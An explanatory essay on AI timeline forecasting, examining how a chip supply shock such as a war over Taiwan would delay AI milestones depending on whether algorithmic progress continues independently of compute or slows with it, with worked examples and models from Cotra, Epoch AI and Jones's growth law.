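# Algorithmic progress after an AI chip supply shock: whether it shortens or lengthens the delay in timeline models

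## What a chip supply shock does to effective compute

An AI chip supply shock is a sudden loss of new AI chips, of chips already installed in data centres, or of both. Forecasters who discuss one usually have a war over Taiwan in mind, since the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips. Companies train today's AI systems with enormous amounts of computation, so a shock would probably delay the date at which AI reaches any given level of ability. Forecasters disagree about the length of the delay, and much of the disagreement is about whether a chip shortage would also slow the search for better methods. AI has advanced through such methods, which get the same ability out of less computation, as well as through more computing power. Better methods would make up part of the loss if researchers kept finding them at the old pace, but the shortage would slow that research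 too if it needs chips.

The dates in this debate come from timeline models, which use growth rates to predict a year. The best-known early one is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report *Biological Anchors*. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI as capable as a person and how fast the available computation was growing, and concluded that there would be enough in the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* traces most of the forecast's error to a single input. Cotra had assumed that better methods would make each unit of computation about 30% more effective each year, and the research institute Epoch AI later measured the gain at 200%. In 2023 Tom Davidson published an updated model with a median date of 2043, which moved to 2030 when John Crox used Epoch's growth rates in it. The rate at which methods improve can therefore shift a forecast by a decade or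 more even when chips arrive on schedule.

### The two factors and their product

*Training compute* (C) is the number of calculations used to train a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its day. *Algorithmic efficiency* (S) is the training compute that methods from a reference date need to reach a given capability, divided by the training compute that today's methods need. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) use an equivalent definition in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* and write it A. In one of their examples, the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, at predicting text fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or a factor of roughly 2.5 per year.

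*Effective compute* is training compute multiplied by S. Suppose a company trains a model with 10²⁵ calculations, using the methods of the reference date, so that S is 1. A year later its researchers need only a third as much computation for the same result, so S is 3, and the company has also tripled its training compute to 3 × 10²⁵. Effective compute is now 9 × 10²⁵, the number of calculations the old methods would have needed to match the new model. Either change alone would have raised effective compute to only 3 × 10²⁵.

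Modellers measure capability by effective compute because capability seems to rise fairly regularly with it. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 tests into one scale and found that scores rise roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute, so each tenfold increase in compute raises the score by about the same amount. Modellers can therefore express a milestone as a multiple of today's effective compute, whether the milestone is human-level AI or a certain *time horizon* (the length of task, measured in skilled-human time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate).

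The product leaves out *experiment compute* (X), the computing power used for research runs that test ideas rather than for the final training of a released model. X is large. Cunningham and colleagues cite Josh You's estimate that only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went into final training runs. Since C and X come from the same data centres, a shock that cuts one will normally cut the other.

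### Losing factories and losing data centres

Factories produce a flow of new chips, and data centres hold the stock. Companies train on the stock, so the two kinds of loss play out very differently. Take a stock that would otherwise triple every year, set today's level at 1, and ignore wear:

| Stock of chips | Today | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shock | 1 | 3 | 9 | 27 |
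| All factories stop | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Half the installed chips lost, factories intact | 0.5 | 2.5 | 8.5 | 26.5 |
| Both | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If the stock of chips triples annually, bombing or seizing half the data centres halves it immediately, but the factories go on delivering 2, then 6, then 18 units a year, and by the third year the gap is under 2%. Losing the factories leaves existing computers working, but three years later the world has one twenty-seventh of the chips it would have had. Most of the existing chips would have years of use left, because two thirds of a stock growing this fast is less than a year old. Eventually they would wear out, and without replacements the figures in the second row of the table would begin to fall.

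In practice, the stock of running chips would keep growing for a while after the factories stopped, because chips take three to six months to go from sale to operation. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 manufacturers had sold computing power equivalent to about 20 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. Given the lag, only some 12 to 16 million of those H100 equivalents were running. If production had stopped then, the running stock would still have grown by between a quarter and two thirds as the remaining chips went into service.

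Growth can slow even if production doesn't stop. By the same Epoch estimates, the world stock tripled during 2025, which implies about 13 million new H100-equivalents that year. If production had then stayed flat, the stock would have grown about 1.7-fold in the next year and 1.4-fold in the year after.

A halt in chip deliveries stops growth in performance per chip as well as in the number of chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) attributes the growth of the leading machines to annual increases of 1.6 times in both. Any better chip designed during the shortage won't increase C until a factory makes it.

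A war confined to Taiwan and its surroundings would threaten the flow of new chips far more than the existing stock, because 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. It would also threaten leading-edge chip factories, which take the longest to rebuild. In its analysis of how long computing projects take, Epoch AI allows one to two years for a typical large data centre, about two for a major upgrade of an existing chip factory, and four to five for a new leading-edge factory. These are peacetime figures. Political urgency might shorten them, while a war that destroyed the toolmakers' supply lines or scattered the engineers might lengthen them.

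### How fast each factor grows

Estimates of growth in AI chip capacity are reasonably close together. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that global AI computing capacity was doubling every seven months, or growing about 3.3 times a year. In October, Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Growth may be slowing further, but the evidence is not statistically significant and may only reflect the wait for Nvidia's next generation of chips. Tripling each year is a fair round estimate for now, though perhaps slightly high.

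The compute used in frontier training runs has grown faster than that, about fivefold a year since 2020, Epoch AI estimates. The leading companies managed this partly by taking a larger share of the world's chips. They can still take more, since the five best-supplied developers together probably used less than half of the total at the end of 2025. Once they can't increase their share any further, their compute growth has to slow towards the growth rate of chip production.

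Growth in algorithmic efficiency is much harder to estimate. The standard historical figure is threefold a year, from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and co-authors, with a 95% interval that now runs from 1.5 to 64. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Ho gave a best guess of about tenfold, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50, and acknowledged that the estimate is rough.

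The estimates of three and ten differ partly because the 2024 paper covered only pre-training, the first phase, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. The tenfold guess also includes post-training, the later phase that produced the recent "reasoning" models. Companies publish very little about how much compute post-training uses, so including it relies more on judgement than measurement. Both figures also include gains that are not strictly algorithmic, because cleaner and better-chosen training data lets a model reach a given level with less compute. Ho suspects that data accounts for most of the gain and prefers the term "software progress".

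Another part comes from fragile statistics. The *Rosetta Stone* paper, from Ho and Denain's group, fitted capability as k · ln(training compute) + b, where k is how strongly capability rises with compute and b is the quality of the methods. It measured k on three families of Meta's LLaMA models, each trained to a common recipe, and averaged the results to 0.168. For frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. But the first two LLaMA families on their own give 5 and 4, and the third gives 20. Each family's slope is estimated from four models, and a modest change in one slope changes the result severalfold. Parker Whitfill raised a more basic objection to this type of estimate in response to one of Ho's papers. Such estimates treat all companies as having equally good methods at any given date,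 which is plainly false, and Whitfill argued that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower.

Estimates of algorithmic progress also depend on which models are compared. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), tracks the model that has reached each level of capability with the least compute so far. Later developers can train a small model on the outputs of a large one (distillation), and the usual accounting leaves out the compute that went into the large model. This saves the later developer compute, but it doesn't produce a model better than the best existing one. Timeline models forecast progress at the frontier, so 60× per year is the wrong rate to use in them, even if distillation doesn't explain all of the measured progress.

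*The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates algorithmic progress at about threefold a year, based on the falling price of running open models after adjusting for cheaper hardware. This doesn't necessarily confirm the 2024 figure, because the cost of training a model needn't fall at the same rate as the cost of running it. Some methods also save more in large training runs than in small ones, so there is no single rate of progress.

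How much a shock slows effective compute depends heavily on whether efficiency grows threefold or tenfold. If chips and efficiency both triple, each supplies half of the growth in effective compute, measured in logarithms. If efficiency grows tenfold while chips triple, chips supply only about a third, so a halt in deliveries would remove a smaller share of the growth. All of these estimates come from years when compute was growing quickly, and none was measured during a shortage. Such observational data can't easily separate progress due to researchers' ingenuity from progress due to having more chips each year.

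### A worked example

In a simple case, C and S both start at 1 today and triple every year, the round rates Cunningham and colleagues use for chips and algorithms in their calibration. Effective compute then grows ninefold a year. If the milestone is 59,049 (9⁵) times today's effective compute, AI reaches it in exactly five years without a shock, when C and S are each 243.

In the shock scenario, compute stays at today's level for three years and then resumes tripling from that level. Three years is longer than Epoch's estimate for upgrading a chip factory and shorter than its estimate for building a new one.

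| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C without the shock | 1 | 3 | 9 | 27 | 81 | 243 |
| C with the shock | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 9 |

The case leaves out wear, chips in transit to data centres, and any rush to catch up afterwards. It also keeps the split of chips between training and experiments fixed, so X freezes and recovers along with C.

The *delay* is the milestone's date with the shock minus its date without it. To calculate it, we need the year in which C × S reaches 59,049, but the table gives only C. Forecasters estimate S using one of two assumptions. Under *independent progress*, algorithmic efficiency keeps its growth rate whatever happens to compute, so S keeps tripling through the freeze. Under *compute-dependent progress*, algorithmic efficiency grows more slowly when research has less compute, so the freeze holds back S as well as C.

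## The case that algorithmic progress softens the shock

Under independent progress, AI keeps advancing through the three-year freeze in the example. By the end, researchers can use the same chips to train a model that would have needed 27 times as many at the start. Without the shock, effective compute would have grown 729-fold over the same period. The freeze still delays AI progress, but by less than three years.

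Two well-known timeline models, Cotra's *Biological Anchors* and a 2023 model from Epoch AI, make this assumption. Both were built to forecast dates for a world in which compute kept growing, and they use the simplest method, which is to give each input its own curve over time and multiply the curves.

### Algorithmic progress as a function of the date

*Transformative AI and Compute*, a walk-through of Cotra's model, breaks the computation a developer can afford in a given year into three factors: how many calculations a dollar buys, how many dollars a developer will spend on one training run, and algorithmic efficiency, meaning how much further each calculation goes than it did in 2020. Each factor follows an S-shaped curve, growing exponentially at first and later levelling off at a ceiling. Cotra assumed that algorithmic progress would halve the compute requirement every two to three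 years, up to a maximum saving of between tenfold and 100,000-fold.

Her explanation of that rate, which Astral Codex Ten reprints, starts from a 2020 measurement by Hernandez and Brown. They retrained image classifiers dating from 2012 to 2019 and found that matching AlexNet, the leading classifier of 2012, took 44 times less computation by 2019, a halving every 16 months. Cotra also cited commercial software for solving mixed integer programs, a class of optimisation problem. Its solving time on fixed hardware halved every 13 months between 1996 and 2017. She chose a slower rate for human-level AI because researchers can tune their methods directly to a narrow benchmark but can't do that for a system nobody has built. Her calculation doesn't depend on how much compute researchers will have for experiments.

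The same is true of the Epoch AI model, known as the Direct Approach. It starts from an estimate of the training compute at which a judge could no longer easily tell an AI's scientific writing from an expert's. Call that requirement T. Transformative AI becomes achievable in the first year t for which

A_t × I_t × F_t > T,

where I is the money spent on the training run, F is the number of calculations per dollar, and A is algorithmic efficiency. The equation for A is

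A_t = κ(10^(r(t − 2022)), 10^a), with κ(v, l) = l(1 − e^(−v/l)).

Here r is the yearly growth of efficiency in powers of ten, and a is the ceiling, also in powers of ten. The function κ returns its first argument almost unchanged while that argument is far below the ceiling, then levels off. The program draws r and a at random at the start of each simulated history and keeps them fixed, so only t changes in the equation from year to year. Cutting I or F to a hundredth of its usual value would not change A.

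Epoch AI based the model's growth rate for algorithmic progress on a study of image classifiers, Erdil and Besiroglu's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* (2022), which gave a rate of about 2.5-fold per year (0.4 powers of ten). It then applied a multiplier from an internal poll to account for the difference between image classification and transformative AI. Epoch AI called the model "fundamentally extrapolative" and contrasted it with models such as Davidson's, which represent the economic processes behind the trends.

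Neither model has a variable for the number of chips. To simulate a war over Taiwan, a forecaster would have to lower calculations per dollar or spending, and algorithmic efficiency would still rise on schedule.

The assumption that algorithms improve at their historical rate regardless of compute matters little until a shock pushes compute off its trend. Historical rates already include whatever help growing compute gave, so while compute stays on trend, a projection by date could be accurate even if every new algorithm was discovered because of more chips.

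### The length of the delay

Write g_C and g_S for the yearly growth rates of compute and algorithmic efficiency in natural logarithms. In the example both are ln 3, or about 1.10. Without a shock, the logarithm of effective compute after t years is

(g_C + g_S) × t.

A freeze of L years starting today removes L years of compute growth. At any date after the freeze ends, the logarithm of effective compute is therefore

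(g_C + g_S) × t − g_C × L.

AI has to make up the missing amount, g_C × L, before it reaches the milestone. Since both factors are growing again by then, it does so at the rate g_C + g_S, which gives

delay = L × g_C / (g_C + g_S).

In the example, the delay is 3 × 1.10 / 2.20, or 1.5 years. AI reaches the milestone after 6.5 years instead of five, when C is about 47 and S is about 1,263. Their product is 59,049, the same as 243 × 243 without the shock.

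In this example, the industry never makes up for its lost chips, and compute stays at 1/27 of its old path. The delay still stays at 1.5 years, because effective compute normally grows 27-fold in that time. For other shocks, if compute is at 1/R of its old path when AI reaches the milestone, the delay is ln R / (g_C + g_S). If the industry brought compute back to a third of its old path by then, the delay would be half a year. If a war destroyed half the installed chips and left the factories intact, compute would be within 2% of its old path after three years, and a milestone reached then would come about three days late.

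The formula's result depends a good deal on the growth rates. The table shows the result for a three-year freeze under four pairs of rates. The first two pairs come from Astral Codex Ten's comparison of Cotra's and Davidson's inputs with Epoch AI's later figures.

| Source of the rates | Compute, per year | Algorithms, per year | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra and Davidson | 2.8× | 1.3× | 2.4 years |
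| Epoch AI's later figures | 3.6× | 3× | 1.6 years |
| The running example | 3× | 3× | 1.5 years |
| Faster algorithms | 3× | 10× | 1.0 year |

Cotra's forecast was too late because it underestimated algorithmic progress. If that progress is independent of compute, the same error would also have made her model exaggerate the effect of a chip shortage. When compute triples annually, the delay is 1.8 years at the low end of Ho's 80% interval for algorithmic progress (2 times a year) and 0.7 years at the high end (50 times a year). Faster progress also brings the example's milestone closer. At tenfold a year, AI reaches it in 3.2 years without the shock and 4.2 years with it.

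The formula only works for milestones that AI reaches after the freeze has ended. During the freeze algorithms are the only source of growth, so a milestone that is M times today's effective compute takes ln M / g_S years instead of ln M / (g_C + g_S). With both factors tripling, the dates are:

| Milestone (multiple of today's effective compute) | Without the shock | With the shock | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
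| 3 | 0.5 years | 1 year | 0.5 years |
| 9 | 1 year | 2 years | 1 year |
| 27 | 1.5 years | 3 years | 1.5 years |
| 81 | 2 years | 3.5 years | 1.5 years |
| 59,049 | 5 years | 6.5 years | 1.5 years |

A near milestone is delayed by fewer years than a distant one because compute has had less time to fall behind. The delay is larger relative to the original wait, though, because more of that wait falls within the freeze, when progress takes twice as long. If the freeze never ended, every milestone would take twice as long to reach, so one five years away would take ten. The factor is (g_C + g_S) / g_S, so it varies with the growth rates. It is about 1.5 when algorithms improve tenfold a year, and about 5 at the rates Cotra and Davidson used.

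These calculations assume constant growth rates, but Cotra and Epoch AI both put a ceiling on algorithmic efficiency. Suppose efficiency in the running example could never exceed 100. It would reach that limit after 4.2 years, with or without the shock, and any further progress toward the milestone would have to come from more compute. AI would reach the milestone after 5.8 years without the shock and 8.8 years with it, so the delay would be the full three years. Under a permanent freeze, AI would never reach it. The ceilings in the two models are mostly too high to affect a milestone a few years away (Epoch AI's median is about 160,000-fold), but Cotra's lowest was only tenfold.

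### Why research might keep its pace

Existing algorithms would survive the loss of a chip factory, because many are already published and companies hold the rest in their code and their employees' memories. A shock therefore shouldn't reduce algorithmic efficiency. But algorithmic progress is independent of the shock only if efficiency also keeps growing at the old rate.

A war around Taiwan would spare most installed AI chips and the researchers who use them. Researchers could still run as many experiments as they do now and spend as much time devising, coding and interpreting them. Better algorithms would also let them do more with a fixed stock of chips. If efficiency triples, a laboratory can train three times as many test models to a given level of performance on the same machines.

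Many of these tests are small. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Revisiting algorithmic progress* argued that researchers mostly ran small experiments and extrapolated in their work on more efficient transformers, the type of network behind language models, and on the Chinchilla scaling laws, which describe how a model's performance depends on its size and training data. By the time they tried a method in a large run, the commenter said, they generally knew how well it would do. If that is typical, laboratories could find and check most improvements without larger machines.

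DeepSeek's experience suggests, though only partially, that a company short of chips can still improve its algorithms. Export controls limit the Chinese company's access to advanced chips. According to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, the final training run of its DeepSeek-V3 model took 2.8 million hours of chip time, while Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model took 30.8 million hours on more powerful chips. DeepSeek achieved strong performance with that amount of compute by changing the network's design and using lower-precision arithmetic. But the 2.8 million hours exclude the experiments that came before the final run, and DeepSeek could learn from competitors whose own compute was growing, which no company could do in a worldwide shortage. DeepSeek's most important innovations also work best at large scale, according to the same analysis.

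### Whether past shares predict the effect of a halt

Erdil and Besiroglu's study also figures in a dispute over how far this argument goes. They compared about a hundred image classifiers and used Shapley values to divide the credit for the improvement among compute, algorithms and data. Shapley values average what each input adds over every order in which the inputs could be added. They attributed roughly 45% of the improvement to more compute, 45% to better algorithms and 10% to more data. Better algorithms had the same effect as doubling the compute budget every nine months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months.

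One commenter applied these shares to proposals for a pause on AI training runs above the current size. The commenter argued that such a pause would stop the growth of training compute but would hardly slow algorithmic progress, which uses its compute in many small runs. By this reasoning, even an indefinite pause would at most roughly double timelines, since algorithms supplied about half of the gains. This is the same calculation as for a permanent freeze, with training compute and algorithms growing at equal rates.

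The commenter thought the true effect would be even smaller, because algorithms seem to account for more of the progress on harder tasks. That part of the argument is weak. Erdil and Besiroglu warned that when researchers measure algorithmic progress by the compute needed to reach a fixed score, the estimated rate can vary about tenfold depending on the score they choose. An old method might need almost unlimited compute to match a modern result, so if the target score is high enough, nearly all the progress is attributed to algorithms. The shares also differ between fields. *Algorithmic progress in language models*, the 2024 paper by Ho and co-authors behind the standard threefold estimate, found that compute had contributed more than algorithms. With those shares, the commenter's method implies that a permanent halt would more than double timelines.

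A second commenter rejected the method altogether. The commenter argued that comparing how much compute old and new algorithms need is useful for forecasting, but can't show what would happen if compute stopped growing, because researchers found the new algorithms by using compute for a great deal of trial and error. The commenter called algorithmic progress "'compute' in a trenchcoat" and gave as one example the shortcut connection, a link that lets signals skip layers of a network. By the commenter's account, researchers had invented it by 1989 but couldn't make much use of it until they had far more compute.

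The second commenter is right on the narrow point about evidence. If every tripling of experiment compute led researchers to triple algorithmic efficiency, and nothing else improved it, the historical record would show compute and algorithms rising together, with each responsible for half the gains. It would look the same if researchers had tripled efficiency every year without needing extra compute. A halt to compute growth would end all progress in the first case but only half in the second. Cotra's figure for optimisation software has the same problem. Running old and new programs on the same machine isolates the gain from better programming, but the programmers had 21 years of ever faster computers on which to develop and test their work.

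None of this shows that algorithmic progress would stop. The shortcut connection had to wait for hardware, but one example doesn't tell us how many of today's ideas are held up in the same way. Forecasters who agree with the second commenter have to add their own assumption. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), for example, assumes that slower growth in compute also slows algorithmic progress.

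The first commenter replied that the second had misread the proposal. During a pause on large training runs, they argued, compute would keep getting cheaper, so researchers could run more and more small experiments. This is a fair defence of the claim about a pause, but it doesn't apply as well to a chip shock, which stops the growth of experiment compute as well. Someone could agree with the first commenter and still expect a permanent halt in chip production to more than double timelines.

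A third participant doubted the estimate even for a pause, because researchers need to check that a method still works at large scale, and even experiments that are small next to a frontier training run are now enormous. The participant thought nobody yet understood very clearly how algorithms improve, and expected a pause to slow AI by more than the shares imply.

*Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* (johnswentworth, 2023) discussed the 44-fold gain in image classifiers, and a critic of the post asked readers to imagine that computers had stopped improving around 2011, when a new high-end graphics card had 3 GB of memory. If compute and algorithms really made separate and equal contributions, AI would have kept advancing at half speed, and somebody would eventually have trained a GPT-4 on those cards. The critic found this absurd, and over such a long period it is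 hard to disagree. It is much more plausible that algorithms would keep improving without better hardware during a three-year freeze starting now, because researchers would have millions of modern chips and presumably a backlog of untried ideas.

Even if algorithms kept improving at the same pace, the calculated delay would depend on a combination of compute and algorithms that nobody has observed. In the running example, the ratio of algorithmic efficiency to compute when AI reaches the milestone is 27 times what it would have been without the shock. A reader asked one of the study's authors whether compute and algorithms were complements, meaning that neither substitutes well for the other. The author answered that the data couldn't settle it, because developers had nearly always used the two in similar proportions, and advised against applying the model to unusual combinations.

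## The case that the shock slows algorithmic progress too

Researchers usually test a new method by training models with it, which requires chips. Tadepalli (2026) points out in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that researchers without compute can't find out which of their ideas work. Epoch AI expects any slowdown in compute to make new algorithms harder to discover, because laboratories would run fewer or smaller experiments.

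To turn this into a delay, a modeller needs an equation for how fast algorithmic efficiency (S) rises for a given amount of experiment compute (X). The standard equation comes from growth economics.

### Jones's law

Many growth models of the early 1990s implied that an economy with more researchers would keep growing faster, rather than just becoming richer. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of the industrialised countries contradicted this, and proposed a modified model. With experiment compute in place of researchers, its central equation is

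dS/dt = θ × X^λ × S^(1−β).

The left-hand side is how fast S is rising, and θ is a constant that makes the units match. The exponent λ describes the returns to running more experiments at the same time. Doubling compute doubles progress if λ is 1 but increases it by only 41% if λ is 0.5, perhaps because teams duplicate each other's work or have already tried their best ideas.

The last term is the effect of past progress on new progress, and β is the difficulty exponent. Its role is easier to see after dividing both sides by S, which gives the growth rate:

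g_S = θ × X^λ / S^β.

If β is positive, a fixed amount of compute produces slower percentage growth as S rises. With β at 1, for example, researchers who never get more chips add the same amount to S every year, which is a shrinking fraction of S.

For S to grow at a steady rate, the top and bottom of that fraction have to rise equally fast. The top grows at λ × g_X and the bottom at β × g_S, so in the long run

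g_S = (λ/β) × g_X.

The growth rate of S tends towards this value. If S grows more slowly, the numerator grows faster than the denominator and growth speeds up; if S grows faster, the opposite happens. Economists call such a model semi-endogenous, because research produces the growth but the long-run rate depends on how fast the research input grows. A laboratory with constant compute would keep improving its algorithms, but it couldn't sustain exponential growth, however large its data centres were.

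If β were zero and λ were 1, the growth rate of S would be proportional to X, so tripling experiment compute would triple the growth rate. If compute tripled every year, progress of threefold a year would become 27-fold a year later and nearly 20,000-fold the year after that. Nothing like this has happened, although companies have increased their compute enormously. So if compute helps research at all, improvements must be getting harder to find, which is what a positive β means. However, the same record also fits a λ of zero, in which case compute doesn't help and algorithmic progress is independent of it.

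The semiconductor industry offers a clearer case of ideas getting harder to find. *Research Papers by Charles I. Jones* summarises a study by Jones, Nick Bloom and others on Moore's Law, the doubling of chip density every two years. Achieving that doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. A constant research staff would presumably have fallen behind the trend. The study covers people designing chips, not compute used to test algorithms, so it supports the general form of the law better than any particular value for AI.

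### The running example

The simplest choice is λ = β = 1, which makes the last term 1 and reduces the law to dS/dt = θ × X. In the example, X and S both triple every year without a shock, so θ must be ln 3, or about 1.10.

During the three-year freeze X stays at 1, so researchers add 1.10 to S each year. It reaches 2.1 after one year, 3.2 after two and 4.3 after three, compared with 27 under independent progress. Then compute starts tripling again:

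| Year | 0 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C and X with the shock | 1 | 1 | 3 | 9 | 27 | 81 | 243 |
| S, independent progress | 1 | 27 | 81 | 243 | 729 | 2,187 | 6,561 |
| S, compute-dependent progress | 1 | 4.3 | 6.3 | 12.3 | 30.3 | 84.3 | 246.3 |
| Effective compute, compute-dependent progress | 1 | 4.3 | 18.9 | 111 | 818 | 6,828 | 59,850 |

AI reaches the milestone of 59,049 about two days before the end of year eight. Without the shock it would have taken five years, so the delay is almost exactly three years, twice the 1.5-year delay when the shock doesn't affect algorithmic progress.

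The research done during the freeze makes little difference to that date. With these exponents, S is a running total of experiment compute. The three frozen years add 3.3 to the total, while the last year before the milestone adds about 160. Laboratories with a hundred times as many chips would soon redo most of what laboratories can do with today's supply.

That research matters more when the milestone is close:

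| Milestone (multiple of today's effective compute) | Delay, independent progress | Delay, compute-dependent progress |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 years | 1.3 years |
| 9 | 1 year | 2.5 years |
| 27 | 1.5 years | 2.7 years |
| 81 | 1.5 years | 2.8 years |
| 59,049 | 1.5 years | 3.0 years |

If the freeze never ended, AI would reach the five-year milestone after ten years under independent progress and after about 54,000 years under Jones's law with these exponents. The second number is not a serious forecast, because it comes from an equation in which only chips can speed up research, and it is extremely sensitive to β. With λ and β both at 0.5, the law fits the same history of steady tripling, but the wait falls to about 440 years. The delay from the three-year freeze is much less sensitive to β. With the same values, S would grow sevenfold instead of 4.3-fold during the freeze, and the delay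 would be 2.9 years.

### Why the delay stops at three years

A shock that slows both factors delays AI by no more than the length of the freeze. If researchers did no work at all during those three years, C, X and S would be the same at the end of the freeze as they are today. Jones's law has no term for the date, so progress would then continue exactly as it would have from today, and AI would reach every milestone three years late.

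Researchers keep working during the freeze, and by its end S is 4.3 rather than 1. Starting from a higher S can only bring the milestone forward, so this shock can delay it by at most three years.

The argument hardly depends on the equation. If every input's path shifts by three years, the output's path does too, whatever the values of λ and β. Adding other inputs, such as the number of researchers, doesn't change the limit as long as the shock doesn't set any of them back by more than three years or destroy what people already know.

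Under Jones's law, the delay to distant milestones also barely depends on how fast algorithms normally improve. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, the example's delay falls to one year under independent progress. Jones's law gives the same tenfold growth from tripling compute if λ stays at 1 and β is lowered to about 0.48, and the delay is then 2.9 years. The choice between the two assumptions therefore matters more to a forecaster who thinks algorithms improve very quickly, because it changes the delay by a factor of about three.

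### When the delay exceeds the lost years

The limit no longer holds if compute grows more slowly after the freeze than it would have otherwise. For example, if chips only double each year once production resumes, instead of tripling, AI reaches the milestone after 10.6 years, a delay of 5.6 years. If the shock didn't slow algorithmic progress, the delay would be 2.3 years. The delay keeps growing for as long as compute growth stays slow, so a more distant milestone would be delayed further.

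Compute growth may well slow even without a war. Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the time between planning an AI model and deploying it, because companies need new data centres and eventually new chip factories. OpenAI's stock of compute was growing about 2.2-fold a year when Epoch made the estimate. At that pace it would have been worth a trillion dollars around 2030, but the longer lead times would delay that until around 2035.

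A slowdown of this kind needn't add to the delay from the shock, however. It comes from the size of the projects, so after a three-year freeze the industry would reach the slowdown three years later, at the same scale, and the whole path would still shift by three years. The delay would be longer only if the war left growth slower than it would have been *at the same scale*, for instance because it ruined toolmakers that take a decade to replace or made investors less willing to pay for the next factory.

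Destroying installed chips would add to the delay. If the war also wiped out half of the existing stock on the first day, companies would need about 0.6 years to regrow it, assuming the stock triples every year, and the delay in the example would be 3.6 years.

### A forecast from compute growth alone

Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker applied Jones's law to AI in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (November 2025). They considered a gradual slowdown rather than a sudden shock, so their forecast illustrates how slower compute growth can cause a long delay without a freeze.

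The three researchers start from two regularities. First, time horizons have grown at a constant rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, found that the time horizon at a 50% success rate doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Second, compute for research and development (C and X together) has grown at a constant rate. The best general data cover only training compute, so they built a series for OpenAI from its tax filings and Epoch AI's estimates. To convert OpenAI's spending into calculations, they had to make some guesses about which chips it used and what it paid.

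The derivation is short. Let the time horizon H be some function of effective compute, C × S. Then

growth of H = ε × (g_C + g_S),

where ε is the elasticity of the time horizon with respect to training compute, or the percentage by which H rises when C rises by 1% and the algorithms stay the same. Jones's law replaces g_S with (λ/β) × g_X. If training and experiments each keep a fixed share of the total, C and X both grow at the same rate g, which gives

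growth of H = ε × (1 + λ/β) × g.

Since the time horizon H and compute have both grown at constant rates, ε must have been constant too. The growth rate of H is then a fixed multiple of the growth rate of compute, so halving compute growth also halves growth in H.

This uses the long-run version of the law, which can be badly wrong when research inputs grow slowly. Jones (2002), in *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas*, argued that the American economy was far from its steady state. AI should approach its steady state much faster because its inputs grow so fast. With λ at 1 and compute tripling annually, half of any gap between the actual and long-run growth rates closes in about eight months. If compute grew 4% a year, a more typical rate for a research input, that would take about 18 years. But the approximation fails in a complete freeze, where the long-run formula gives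 no algorithmic progress and the full law gives a 4.3-fold gain in three years.

The result that halving compute growth halves progress also depends more on Jones's law than on the two regularities. Both regularities would hold equally well if S grew at a constant rate regardless of compute growth. In that case, if compute and algorithms had been growing equally fast, halving compute growth would cut growth in the time horizon by only a quarter.

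Whitfill, Snodin and Becker tested one part of the argument, the assumption that the elasticity ε is constant. If it is, models built with the same algorithms but different amounts of compute should fall on a straight line when time horizon is plotted against compute on logarithmic scales, and the slope should be the same for different algorithms. They checked this with two families of open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. They inferred most of the time horizons from scores on other benchmarks, but they ran the Llama models on METR's own tasks, with less care than METR normally takes.

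A single slope fitted all 30 data points fairly well. It explained 90.6% of the variation that remained after each combination of model family and benchmark was given its own starting level (shared-slope R² = 0.906). The line flattened somewhat for the largest models, possibly because Meta trained its small and large Llama models on the same amount of text, which is wasteful for some sizes. Replacing actual compute with the smallest amount that could have produced the same training result raised R² to 0.949.

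The estimated elasticity of time horizon with respect to training compute was about 0.45, so ten times the compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long. Combining this with METR's trend gives algorithmic progress of about 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% interval of roughly 2 to 37. This result is a useful check on the standard threefold estimate because it includes post-training, though the elasticity comes from only two model families.

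The researchers acknowledge that the test can't distinguish their model from others with a constant elasticity. Each model family holds its algorithms fixed, so it can't show how developers came up with them or whether they could have done so with fewer chips. The test therefore supports the step from effective compute to time horizons, but not the step from experiment compute to algorithms, which determines how much a chip shock would slow research.

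The forecast uses OpenAI's own projections of its compute spending up to 2030, as reported in September 2025, and assumes that spending then keeps growing at the 2029–2030 rate. It also assumes that the number of calculations per dollar keeps improving at its 2018–2025 pace. Under these assumptions, OpenAI's compute grows at close to its historical rate until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards. AI would be able to do one-month tasks with 50% reliability in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend had continued.

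The delay is longer for higher reliability. AI reaches 80% reliability on one-month tasks seven years later than the trend suggests. The 80% time horizon is always shorter than the 50% one, so it is further from one month when growth slows, and more of its growth happens at the slower pace. Longer tasks are delayed more for the same reason.

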